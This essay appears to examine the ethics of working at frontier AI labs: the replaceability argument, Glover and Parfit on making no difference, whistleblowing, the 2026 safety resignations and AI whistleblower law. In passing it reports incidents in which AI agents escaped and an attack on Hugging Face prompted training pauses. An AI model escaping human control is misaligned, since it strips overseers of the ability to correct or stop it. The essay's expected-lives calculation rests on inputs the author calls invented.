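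The replaceability argument holds only if the outcome would be the same whoever did the work, and a company would not pay a top researcher millions if it thought that hiring her instead of the next candidate had no effect. High pay doesn't prove that she is vastly better, though. If a new model will earn $1 billion a month, a researcher who gets it finished one day sooner is worth about $33 million to the lab, even if she is only slightly better than the next candidate. A lab may also pay to keep her away from a rival.

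Small teams make people harder to replace. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told investors he had become more convinced that small groups of very talented people do the best frontier research. In a group of twenty, only one person may remember why an earlier training run failed, and an equally talented replacement would need months to catch up.

A lab may also be able to replace any one researcher but not all of them at once. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, hundreds of employees threatened to leave, and he then regained control. OpenAI could not have replaced that many people in a week.

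AI that does research will change how replaceable researchers are, probably in two stages. At first it makes each researcher more valuable. If she directs AI agents that do the work of ten people, the lab loses more than one person's work when she leaves, at least until a colleague takes over the agents. Later, if AI can choose and run experiments without her, the lab can replace her by buying more computing power. It would then be close to true that the work would get done without her, but the people who approve training and releases would still matter.

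Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, told The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* in May 2026 that he thinks labs might automate AI research within one to four years. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* warns lab employees that their rare expertise and influence "may disappear soon". A researcher who accepts this forecast can't use it to excuse her work today, while she is still hard to replace. If she helps to automate research, she also lets the people who come after her argue that the work would get done without them.

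### The difference one person makes

A rough calculation shows how complete the replacement has to be before a refusal achieves nothing. Suppose that:

- 2,000 researchers worldwide are advancing frontier models, and at their present pace they will build a superhuman AI in five years;
- 1% fewer researchers would slow progress by 0.5%, since progress also depends on computing power;
- each year of delay would lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, because safety research would have more time.

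If one average researcher stays out of the field for the five years and nobody replaces her, the workforce shrinks by 0.05% and progress slows by 0.025%, so the superhuman AI arrives about 11 hours later. A year's delay would save 80 million lives on average (1% of eight billion), so 11 hours would save about 100,000.

A lab that loses a researcher will hire someone else, but if it hires from a rival, the rival then has a vacancy too. The effect of leaving therefore depends on how much work the whole field loses. When one researcher leaves the field, pay rises slightly, which attracts some newcomers and leads labs to hire a little less. If a 1% rise in pay attracts *s*% more researchers and makes labs want *d*% fewer, the field loses *d* / (*s* + *d*) of a researcher, or half a researcher if *s* and *d* are equal.

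| Share of her work that others replace | Delay | Lives saved on average by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 hours | 100,000 |
| 50% | 5.5 hours | 50,000 |
| 99% | 7 minutes | 1,000 |
| All | None | None |

Under these assumptions, even 99% replacement leaves a thousand lives at stake in one person's choice. The inputs are invented, and different ones would considerably change the second half of the argument. If superhuman AI would immediately prevent all of the roughly 170,000 deaths that occur each day, about 39,000 people would die because of a 5.5-hour delay. The refusal would still save more lives than were lost to the delay, but not if a year's delay cut the risk by only half a percentage point. Delay could even add to the danger because, as 80,000 Hours points out, computing power might keep growing in the meantime and make later progress more sudden.

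If others would do part of a researcher's work if she didn't, the harm and the benefit she adds by doing it shrink in the same proportion. This can make harmful work less harmful, but it can't make it good. It affects her decision mainly because her salary and her other opportunities stay the same. If others would do 99% of her work, a small advantage to herself or to someone else weighs a hundred times more heavily against the harm than if nobody would.

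The calculation should also include what else she could do. If refusing would free her to work on safety at an independent institute, the good she would do there is a reason to refuse, even if her replacement at the lab does the job just as well.

### Glover and Parfit on making no difference

The philosopher Jonathan Glover's 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" examines the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway. In one example, a scientist thinks his country should not develop chemical weapons but takes a job developing them because someone else would. Glover observes that a hired killer could use the same excuse, since somebody can always be found for that job too. But Glover can't simply dismiss the excuse, because he is a consequentialist and agrees that results are what matter.

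Glover first separates acts that make a tiny difference from acts that make none. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that when many small acts add up to a noticeable harm, each person has caused a share of it, which he calls the principle of divisibility. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) compares such cases with pollution and contrasts them with elections, where a vote changes the winner only at a threshold.

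Speeding up AI is more like stealing beans than voting, since each researcher brings the next system slightly closer. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours argued that one more person hardly matters, because about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021. But if those authors together raised the risk of extinction by one percentage point, each one's share would be about 13,000 expected deaths. The adviser also thought that a safety-minded person might learn enough from such work to do more good later. That could be true, but she would need to do a great deal of good to outweigh her share of the harm.

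The bandit example doesn't refute the claim about replacement, however. If a reserve bandit is waiting to take the place of anyone who stays at home, staying at home saves no beans. Glover points instead to side effects. A respected scientist who takes a weapons job makes such work more respectable among his colleagues, while one who refuses on principle makes it slightly less respectable. The refuser can also campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. A scientist who takes the job and secretly works slowly, as someone in George's position might, has to deceive his employer every day, and the habit of deception may spread to the rest of his life.

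Side effects can also build on themselves in what Glover calls a spiral. People sell a falling currency because others are selling it, which makes it fall further. Similarly, a few refusals might lead other recruits to ask what is wrong with a job, which would make further refusals easier. But Glover admits that side effects don't always settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects may influence nobody by refusing.

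Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), shows that thinking about replacements can lead people to do more good. In his example, a hundred miners are trapped underground, and four people can save them by standing on a platform that raises a lift. Three are on their way. If I join them, we save the miners. If I go elsewhere, I can save ten other people by myself, and a fifth person will take my place on the platform. I should save the ten. If I credited myself with saving a quarter of the miners, I would choose those twenty-five over the ten, and the ten would die even though the miners would have been saved without me.

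A safety researcher can reason the same way. If a frontier lab could easily find someone as good as her, she might do more for safety at a government institute, which would struggle to match the lab's pay.

But Parfit denies that an act is not wrong just because it makes no difference. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, but together they killed him. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it alone makes nobody worse off. So when researchers build a dangerous model together, the presence of the others doesn't excuse any of them.

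This applies less clearly to a researcher whose job someone else would take. Parfit says that the people who together cause a harm are the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently. If many applicants are waiting for every job, that group includes them. They would have taken the jobs, but it seems wrong to say they helped build a model they never worked on. Kutz's view of complicity fits this case better, because on his view people are responsible for what they intentionally take part in.

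Some people refuse simply because they don't want to be the ones who cause the harm. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said that lies might come into the world and even rule it, but not with his help. Glover thinks people who follow it can care too much about their own innocence while others suffer for it. For example, if Jim refuses to shoot, twenty people die instead of one.

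That objection has little force if someone else would do the researcher's work equally well. If her refusal would achieve nothing, it would also harm nobody else, except people who depend on her income, and she would lose at most a salary. The replaceability argument therefore gives her no reason to take the job, so she needs some other reason to take it. Musk, for instance, said in June 2025 that AI was "happening whether I do it or not", and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. His preference for participating explains why he joined in, while his belief that AI was coming anyway may explain only why he stopped resisting it.

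### A careful person inside the lab

Refusing does harm other people if the substitute would be worse. Many who work at frontier labs for safety reasons rely on this stronger argument, that a careful person makes a difference by taking a job a careless one would otherwise fill. The argument can also apply to a whole company. According to Rediff, Coxon wrote when he resigned that people at Anthropic believe nobody else will act responsibly.

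Someone who uses both arguments has to explain why she is replaceable in one respect and not in the other. She might say that her substitute would be just as good at making models stronger but would care less about safety. That is possible, but it supports her case only if her care changes what the lab does.

80,000 Hours thinks working at an AI lab can help, in the right job. It recommends considering roles in safety research, in protecting model weights from theft, and in designing a lab's safety policies. Someone inside has stronger models to study, more computing power and better-informed colleagues. Todd adds that safety research helps only if someone works out how to build it into the product, which is easier from inside. Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, points out that new kinds of bad behaviour can appear suddenly in a new generation of models, so outsiders with older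 models may find them too late.

A few people might be enough to make a difference. Redwood Research argues in "ten people on the inside" that even at a reckless company, a handful of staff could put the easiest and most useful safeguards in place. Todd expects the first few to achieve the most, because they can take the easiest opportunities, and they could also raise the alarm if something went badly wrong. He finds it frightening to imagine top labs where nobody worries about safety.

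The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the funder Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to join Anthropic and help design the character of its model, Claude. He believes that companies like Anthropic are building technology with a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He works there anyway because he thinks he can help, and he also supports efforts to restrain every developer.

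Insiders have had some influence. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI employees who raised concerns about the company's political activities got clarifications and commitments from it. Others have applied their experience after leaving. Jade Leung, who led OpenAI's governance work, became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute.

It is easy to overestimate one person's influence, though. If one researcher could cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, 100 like her would eliminate a 10% risk. But a researcher can do more good than harm with a much smaller effect. In the calculation above, a half-replaced researcher who speeds up AI adds about six in a million to the chance of extinction. If her job also involves safety, her work does more good than harm when it reduces the risk by more than that, compared with the work of whoever would otherwise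 have the job.

### Why joining may backfire

*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the opposite advice. Its author always answers "No" when engineers ask whether to work at a frontier lab. The essay argues that the labs mainly produce research that makes AI more capable, and that none is on track to solve the hard problems of alignment. On this view, a careful employee mostly helps a dangerous project succeed.

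80,000 Hours agrees about most jobs. It advises against work that mainly speeds up AI progress, and against roles in sales, fundraising or communications unless the applicant strongly trusts the company. In 2024 it judged that improving models after pretraining speeds up AI less than pretraining does. That judgment is now outdated, because much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining.

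Safety work can also speed up AI, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk overall. Todd thinks that whether safety work at a lab seems worthwhile depends largely on how likely someone thinks catastrophe is. People who think alignment is hopeless see a pause as the only way to avoid catastrophe, and they consider safety research inside a lab a distraction at best. People who expect humanity to get through but want to improve the odds are much keener on these jobs.

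A respected safety researcher also lends a lab some of her reputation, much as Glover's scientist does for weapons research. Recruits may join because she is there, and politicians may worry less. Doing good work doesn't prevent this harm and may even increase it, since a famous expert reassures outsiders more than an unknown one does, even if managers ignore her.

The job may also change her mind for bad reasons. Todd warns that people become more like their colleagues, and that it is suspiciously convenient to conclude that the best way to help the world is to join a famous, fast-growing company that pays extremely well. Shares often reward people for staying, and 80,000 Hours says this can keep them in a job after they think they should leave. Carlsmith accepted shares in Anthropic for the time being but conceded that they could bias his decisions. Some of his new colleagues doubt that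 the money affects them much, but people can't reliably notice their own biases.

A lab can also gradually move someone into a more harmful job. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting other roles to people who had applied to work on reducing catastrophic risks. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, which would have made someone who left disillusioned less useful to people outside the company.

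When 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) revised their advice, events at OpenAI had made them more worried about such jobs. The company had publicly promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on aligning superintelligence, but reportedly did not deliver it. Several senior safety staff left in the spring of 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Todd exaggerates when he says that nearly everyone especially concerned about safety has left OpenAI over the years, but the departures support his view that most people can't work for long at a company whose mission they reject.

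80,000 Hours has a connection to Anthropic, one of the labs it discusses. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity's largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The charity discloses this, and its advice on lab jobs is hardly promotional, but the connection is a reason to check its judgements about which companies are responsible.

### Evidence that would help decide

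Records of disputes inside the labs would be the best evidence of whether careful employees make a difference. An embedded evaluator could count how often staff objected to a training run or release on safety grounds, how often managers changed their plans, and how much the changes cost. A few famous cases can't show how often insiders win. The testers who disliked the GPT-4o update lost the argument, while somebody presumably argued successfully for cancelling GPT-6.1. Even a complete record of disputes would miss plans that managers dropped because they expected an objection.

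A lab could use its hiring records to test how replaceable people are, by comparing the work of people it ranked first for a job with that of runners-up it hired after the first choice declined. It could also check how long each post stayed empty and whether the new person came from another lab. For safety posts, it would need to compare how often first choices and runners-up found serious problems or persuaded managers to act, because people with the same technical skill may differ in these respects.

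To find out whether the job changes people's views, researchers could ask new employees for their risk estimates on the day they join, then ask again each year, including after they leave. They would also need to survey people who turned down an offer, because events like those of 2026 affect everyone's views. If those who joined became much less worried than those who declined, they might have absorbed the company's attitude or learned something reassuring inside. Forecasts could help separate these explanations, because people who had learned something should predict the next year's incidents better than those who declined.

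The effect of safety work on speed would be the hardest to measure. Researchers could look at how soon a lab used a new alignment method in a product, and whether it then spent the extra revenue on stronger models. But they would still have to guess what the lab would have done without the method.

Someone deciding on a job offer this month can't wait for such studies. Todd suggests asking close friends to be blunt, and giving them a written commitment like "if this happens, I will do that". A researcher who intends to reduce risk from inside a lab could list the events that would convince her she was failing, such as managers overruling her on a serious danger twice in a year, or moving her to work that mainly makes models stronger. If she can't think of anything to list, her belief that she is helping doesn't depend on what the lab does.

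## Speaking out, refusing and resigning

A researcher who decides that her lab is doing wrong can try to change it or leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called these responses voice and exit. An unhappy customer has much the same choice, to complain or buy elsewhere. Managers take a complaint more seriously if the person making it could leave. But if leaving is very easy, people go before they have tried to fix anything. Hirschman thought loyalty could keep them long enough to speak up.

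A lab employee uses voice when she raises an objection with her manager, refuses a task, signs a letter or informs a regulator. If she resigns quietly, she uses only exit. A public resignation combines the two, but she then loses access to the people who make the decisions.

### When whistleblowing is permitted or required

Whistleblowing means warning people outside an organisation about serious wrongdoing or danger inside it. The philosopher Richard De George worked out the best-known conditions for it in the early 1980s, using the case of the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. In his textbook *Business Ethics*, an employee may blow the whistle if she meets three conditions:

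1. Her company's product or policy will do serious harm to the public.
2. She has reported the danger to her immediate superior.
3. If that achieved nothing, she has tried the other channels inside the company, up to the board of directors if necessary.

She has a duty to blow the whistle if she meets two more:

4. She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial person that she is right.
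5. She has good reason to believe that going public will bring about the necessary change, and the chance of success is worth the risk to herself.

De George made the duty hard to trigger because whistleblowers often lose their jobs, and he didn't think morality requires people to be heroes.

The conditions suit a faulty car better than a frontier model. Ford had crash-test results, but a lab employee can usually show only that a model might cause a catastrophe. Taken literally, the first condition would wrongly forbid her to warn anyone about a 10% chance of disaster.

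The fifth condition has a similar problem. Suppose a public warning has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping a release that carries a 1% risk of killing everyone. The warning would save 80,000 lives on average. But an employee who knows those odds has no good reason to believe she will succeed, so De George would say she has no duty to speak. But a lower standard would give many people a duty to make alarming claims they couldn't support.

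No document can prove that a model will escape human control, but a researcher can often get around this problem by making a narrower claim. She might say that a manager cancelled a test or that the company broke its own safety framework, which an email can prove and an impartial outsider can check.

The second and third conditions assume that senior managers don't know about the danger or won't admit it. An employee at Anthropic has little to gain by telling Dario Amodei that AI might cause a catastrophe, since he has published his own estimate of that risk. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that when Jacob Coxon left the company, he said he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. Coxon objected to the whole project and revealed no hidden fault in it, so he resembles a conscientious objector more than De George's whistleblower.

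In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), the philosopher Michael Davis bases the duty to speak out on complicity instead. He noted that some famous whistleblowers, such as Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who testified after the Challenger disaster, spoke too late to prevent the harm. Davis thinks an employee must speak if her own work will otherwise contribute to a serious wrong by her organisation. This account suits AI better, because exposing people to an unjustifiable risk wrongs them even before any harm occurs. But Davis also requires the employee's belief to be justified and true, so she must still be right that the risk is unjustifiable.

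### Scientists who objected before AI

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb. He left after learning in late 1944 that Germany had given up its attempt, as he recalled in *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985). He agreed not to tell his colleagues why, so his departure could not encourage anyone to follow him, and it had no visible effect on the bomb. His influence came later, through the Pugwash conferences, which he helped to found in 1957. They brought Western and Soviet scientists together to discuss nuclear weapons, and he and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

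Leo Szilard, who had helped to start the American bomb programme, stayed in it and protested from inside. In July 1945 he and 69 colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb against Japan unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. An internal protest depends on the people it criticises to pass it on. Szilard sent the petition through official channels, where General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, delayed it, and Truman apparently never saw it.

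Biologists had more success in the 1970s with recombinant DNA, a technique for joining genes from different organisms. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new toxin genes, because the bacteria might escape. According to Berg, scientists universally observed this moratorium. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with safety rules, which required stronger containment for riskier experiments and postponed the most dangerous ones.

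The moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments held partly because it was short and covered a precise list of experiments. Few laboratories could do the work, and nobody was yet selling products made with it. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, also made following safety rules a condition of its grants. Berg wrote in Nature in 2008 that most of the scientists had worked in public institutions, where they could speak freely, while many of their successors worked for companies. Nearly all frontier AI researchers work for companies, and a pause would cost those companies billions.

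The biologists' letter clearly caused the pause, since laboratories had no other reason to stop. It is much less certain that the pause prevented any harm, because the experiments turned out to be safer than Berg and his colleagues had feared, and regulators later relaxed the rules.

### Google and the Pentagon

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used AI to analyse drone footage. Several resigned, and Google abandoned the project, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. That June, Bloomberg reported that nine Google engineers had refused to build a security feature the company needed for classified government work, and that the company had postponed it.

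The protest almost certainly changed Google's decision, because the company had defended the contract until its staff objected. But the Pentagon continued Project Maven with other contractors. In February 2025, less than seven years after making its promise, Google removed the language about weapons and surveillance from its principles.

The same tactics failed in 2026. About 600 Google employees signed a petition in April against classified military work, but Google signed a new agreement with the Pentagon anyway. Roughly one in three hundred employees of Google's parent company supported this petition, compared with about one in twenty for the earlier one. Google's rivals had also accepted similar terms, except for Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered defence contractors to stop using its products within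 six months, which showed Google's managers what could happen if they refused too. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, spent months trying to stop the agreement. He wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and ways to oversee military use, according to Free Press Journal's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*. He sent it to Demis Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. They didn't act on it before Google signed. The contract states that the system isn't intended for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but gives Google no right to veto lawful military decisions. Turner left in June without another job and declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team.

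In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner claims only that he may have made the Pentagon more hesitant. But he did persuade Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. Dean, Hassabis and DeepMind had pledged in 2018 not to take part in developing lethal autonomous weapons. After Google signed its deal with the Pentagon, Turner argued in a post under the name turntrout that the people who had made the pledge should explain themselves, renounce the pledge or quit. Dean left Google that summer. Turner welcomed this but added in an update to his essay that no public information connects Dean's departure with the deal.

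### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo forced a change at OpenAI in 2024 by refusing to sign its agreement not to criticise the company. Departing employees who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo's were worth nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After the press reported the terms in May, OpenAI let him and the other former employees keep their shares.

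This is the clearest case of an AI researcher's protest working. OpenAI reversed its policy within days of the reports and had no other apparent reason to do so. The case also fits De George's conditions unusually well, because the contracts were written evidence and the company could fix the problem cheaply, whereas delaying a model is much more expensive.

That June, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the dangers they feared were not yet illegal. They asked the companies to drop agreements that stop staff from criticizing them over safety, set up anonymous ways to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and not punish employees who go public after other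 channels fail.

California required large developers to set up anonymous internal reporting channels the following year. The letter may have helped, but an earlier California bill had proposed whistleblower protections for AI employees months before the letter. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that some OpenAI employees had also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, that the company's agreements discouraged staff from talking to regulators. Senator Charles Grassley's office received the complaint, and ten months later he introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers. The complaint probably influenced the bill, though other politicians had also read about the agreements.

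Employees who object internally still risk their jobs. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, retaliation is very hard to prove in such a case, and coworkers who can't tell what happened may keep quiet.

### The resignations of 2026

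Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. In a public letter, he warned that "the world is in peril" from AI, biological weapons and other connected crises. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, but he named no decision that Anthropic should reverse, so the letter gave outsiders nothing specific to demand. About two weeks later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its safeguards were inadequate.

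Coxon's resignation on 8 September was more pointed. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, and he said he was leaving the industry altogether, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, but kept his shares in OpenAI. He told Mills that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners, and that people at Anthropic sometimes seemed too afraid of OpenAI and China.

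Giving up shares is good evidence that Coxon meant what he said, though it doesn't show that he was right. His OpenAI shares aren't an obvious motive for his accusations, since he accused both companies.

He also wanted other researchers to act. In his thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* carried in Turkish, he asked whether they would want to start training a superintelligence without thoroughly understanding its mind. He also asked whether they should keep their heads down because it was happening anyway, or demand different conditions. He was optimistic about coordination and thought the attack on Hugging Face had made an agreement between American labs more achievable. He wrote that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

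Days later, Bilal Chughtai announced that he had left Google DeepMind, where he worked on alignment. According to Asianet Newsable, he called the current understanding of how to align AI's goals with people's "extremely rudimentary". He asked companies to be more open and to agree on a slower pace, and said that in his next job he would help more people work on reducing catastrophic risk.

His colleague Josh Engels had left about three weeks earlier to join METR after turning down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Free Press Journal. Engels had enjoyed his work at DeepMind. He said nobody knows how to make AI safe enough to build its own successors. He planned to study how misalignment arises in training and whether existing safeguards work.

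Engels made his decision before Coxon posted, so Coxon's post does not fully explain the two announcements. Neither announcement can be shown to have changed Google's plans. Hassabis had backed Amodei's call to slow down before Chughtai's post, and Google kept releasing models afterwards.

In October David Robinson, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, announced his resignation in The Atlantic. According to Sky News Arabia's *باحث سابق في غوغل يحذر من خطر جائحة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*, he urged AI companies to learn from safety experts in other industries and to make sure their most capable models behave safely even without direct human supervision.

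### Agreeing in public and staying

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon but did not resign. He agreed that AI could kill everyone. He said Anthropic was trying its best, but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for ...". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees are more concerned. He said researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

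These posts are among the few effects we can trace directly to Coxon, because both men were answering him. They may also be more informative than his resignation. A pretraining researcher can say the safety work is inadequate, but Hubinger runs much of it and had a clear interest in making it sound better. Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run in November because its alignment and security weren't yet good enough. That is consistent with his warning, but no public evidence shows that his post caused the delay.

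Hubinger's position raises the question of why he keeps working there. He would presumably answer, as many safety researchers do, that a careful person can do more good inside the company. Outsiders can at least judge that answer, because he has admitted what he thinks of the company's progress.

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from staff at the frontier labs, appeared that July with more than 1,100 signatures and had over 1,300 by September. The signatories asked the American government to support work on the tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately. People who disagreed about when to slow down could still agree that it should be possible. A manager would also find it harder to punish a thousand signatories than one.

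Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to employees' concerns. But the incidents that summer would explain the pauses even without the letter, because both companies paused the kinds of work in which agents had escaped. The letter more plausibly influenced Amodei, whose essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, about six weeks later, repeated the letter's title almost word for word. He had worried about AI risk for years, though, so the letter may have influenced his timing and wording more than his opinion.

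### What changed after Coxon's post

American politicians talked about AI far more urgently after Coxon's thread, but many of their proposals were older. Members of Congress had introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require outside checks on AI developers, and the AI Kill Switch Act in July. Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Coxon by promising a bill to ban superintelligence (Huamani, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026), but he had already announced the bill on 3 September (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Two members of the House announced a bill on rogue AI agents the day after the thread and cited Hugging Face as their reason.

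A week after the thread, senators were debating whether to make companies prove that they take reasonable precautions, Reuters reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). It also reported that alarm had grown after Coxon resigned. By then the companies' heads had also called for a slowdown, so his influence is hard to separate from theirs.

On 16 September Senator John Kennedy tried to speed up a bill requiring an emergency off switch for advanced AI, using a procedure that any one senator can block. Rand Paul blocked the attempt, objecting that such a broad rule might affect search engines and medical software, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

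The Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Some of them may have been concerned about electricity bills rather than human extinction. At the start of December, one of the FRONTIER Act's authors was still rewriting it.

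The Israeli newspaper Globes credited Coxon with a more surprising effect, the delay of OpenAI's sale of shares to the public. Altman said that a sale in 2026 would be inadvisable, mainly because of growing concerns about safety. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* asked whether Coxon had stopped the sale or merely prompted OpenAI to announce a delay it had already planned. The second is more likely, because Nolan reported the day after the thread that OpenAI's timetable had already slipped towards 2027. Anthropic, which Coxon had just left, sold its shares in November as planned.

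His resignation therefore drew a lot of public attention, but its effect on laws and companies was much less certain. That is still more than most resignations achieve. His timing was good because Hugging Face had recently given the public an example of the danger he described.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can investigate it. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This helps with the problem of proof in cases like the OpenAI executive's.

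But SB 53 covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A pretraining researcher like Coxon might not qualify. The danger must also be catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The danger that a model could help someone poison twenty people would not meet that threshold, although an employee worried about it could rely on SB 53 if the company had also broken the law's other rules. Other employees in California can use an older state law that protects reports of illegal conduct. Neither law gives a researcher a general right to publish her concerns on social media.

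Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further by protecting employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one had broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues point out that this standard has applied to federal employees for decades, and that courts haven't required the danger to be catastrophic. The bill would also stop companies from using contracts signed in advance to force disputes into private arbitration.

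The bill has made little progress since Grassley introduced it in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Grassley tried to speed up his bill in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

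Another federal bill could weaken the Californian protection. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the FRONTIER Act as introduced would replace state laws on frontier safety, including California's, with federal rules. The version under revision in December would override only weaker state laws. Under the original version, employees could lose a protection they already have before Congress agrees on a new one.

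The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors, former employees and job applicants as well as current staff. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee can report her company for failing to. She may go public if the authorities don't act in time, or if she reasonably believes that the danger to the public is imminent or obvious. A disaster that might happen in five years will rarely meet that description. Most frontier researchers work in the United States, where a European court can do little to get them their jobs back.

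All these laws protect people from retaliation, so they do little for someone who resigns. Coxon lost his unvested shares because he left early, not as a punishment. Grassley's bill also offers no rewards, whereas the SEC pays people who report financial fraud a share of the fines. That system would be difficult to copy for AI safety, because there is no fine to share when a company creates a danger without breaking the law.

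### Whether the cautious should leave

When someone resigns over safety, the company loses a worried employee it may need. Hirschman noticed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so an organisation loses the critics most likely to improve it. If 20 of the 100 people on a project oppose a release and ten of them resign, the opposition falls from 20% to 11%, or to 10% if the company replaces them with people who don't oppose the release.

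This loss is serious only if the critics had influence. Coxon could not decide when Anthropic released a model, and Turner's managers had ignored him for months. A safety lead who must approve releases gives up much more by leaving. But Benjamin Todd argues that staff who stay might be the ones to notice something wrong during a training run, and even a researcher with little influence loses that chance to raise the alarm when she leaves.

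People who leave can also put their caution to use elsewhere. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence, resigned in May 2024. He complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and then joined Anthropic, probably strengthening a rival of OpenAI. Engels went to an organisation that checks the labs. METR has since examined Anthropic's internal data, so an evaluator may see much of what an employee sees without depending on the company for her salary, though she still depends on it for access.

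The argument for staying also has a weakness. It gets stronger as an AI company becomes more reckless, so an employee who relies on it will never find a reason to leave. Hirschman wrote about similar reasoning among American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but rarely resigned over it. They could tell themselves that the worse the policy became, the more the government needed them. Their colleagues came to expect their objections, listened politely and carried on, and could tell themselves that they had heard the other side.

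Hirschman's point about credible exit suggests that threatening to leave may be more powerful than leaving, especially if many people threaten together. This worked for OpenAI employees in November 2023, but they were asking for Altman's return as chief executive, and Microsoft had offered them all jobs. Employees who threatened to quit over an unsafe release would find it harder to get such an offer, because few companies would hire hundreds of expensive researchers who want to work more slowly.
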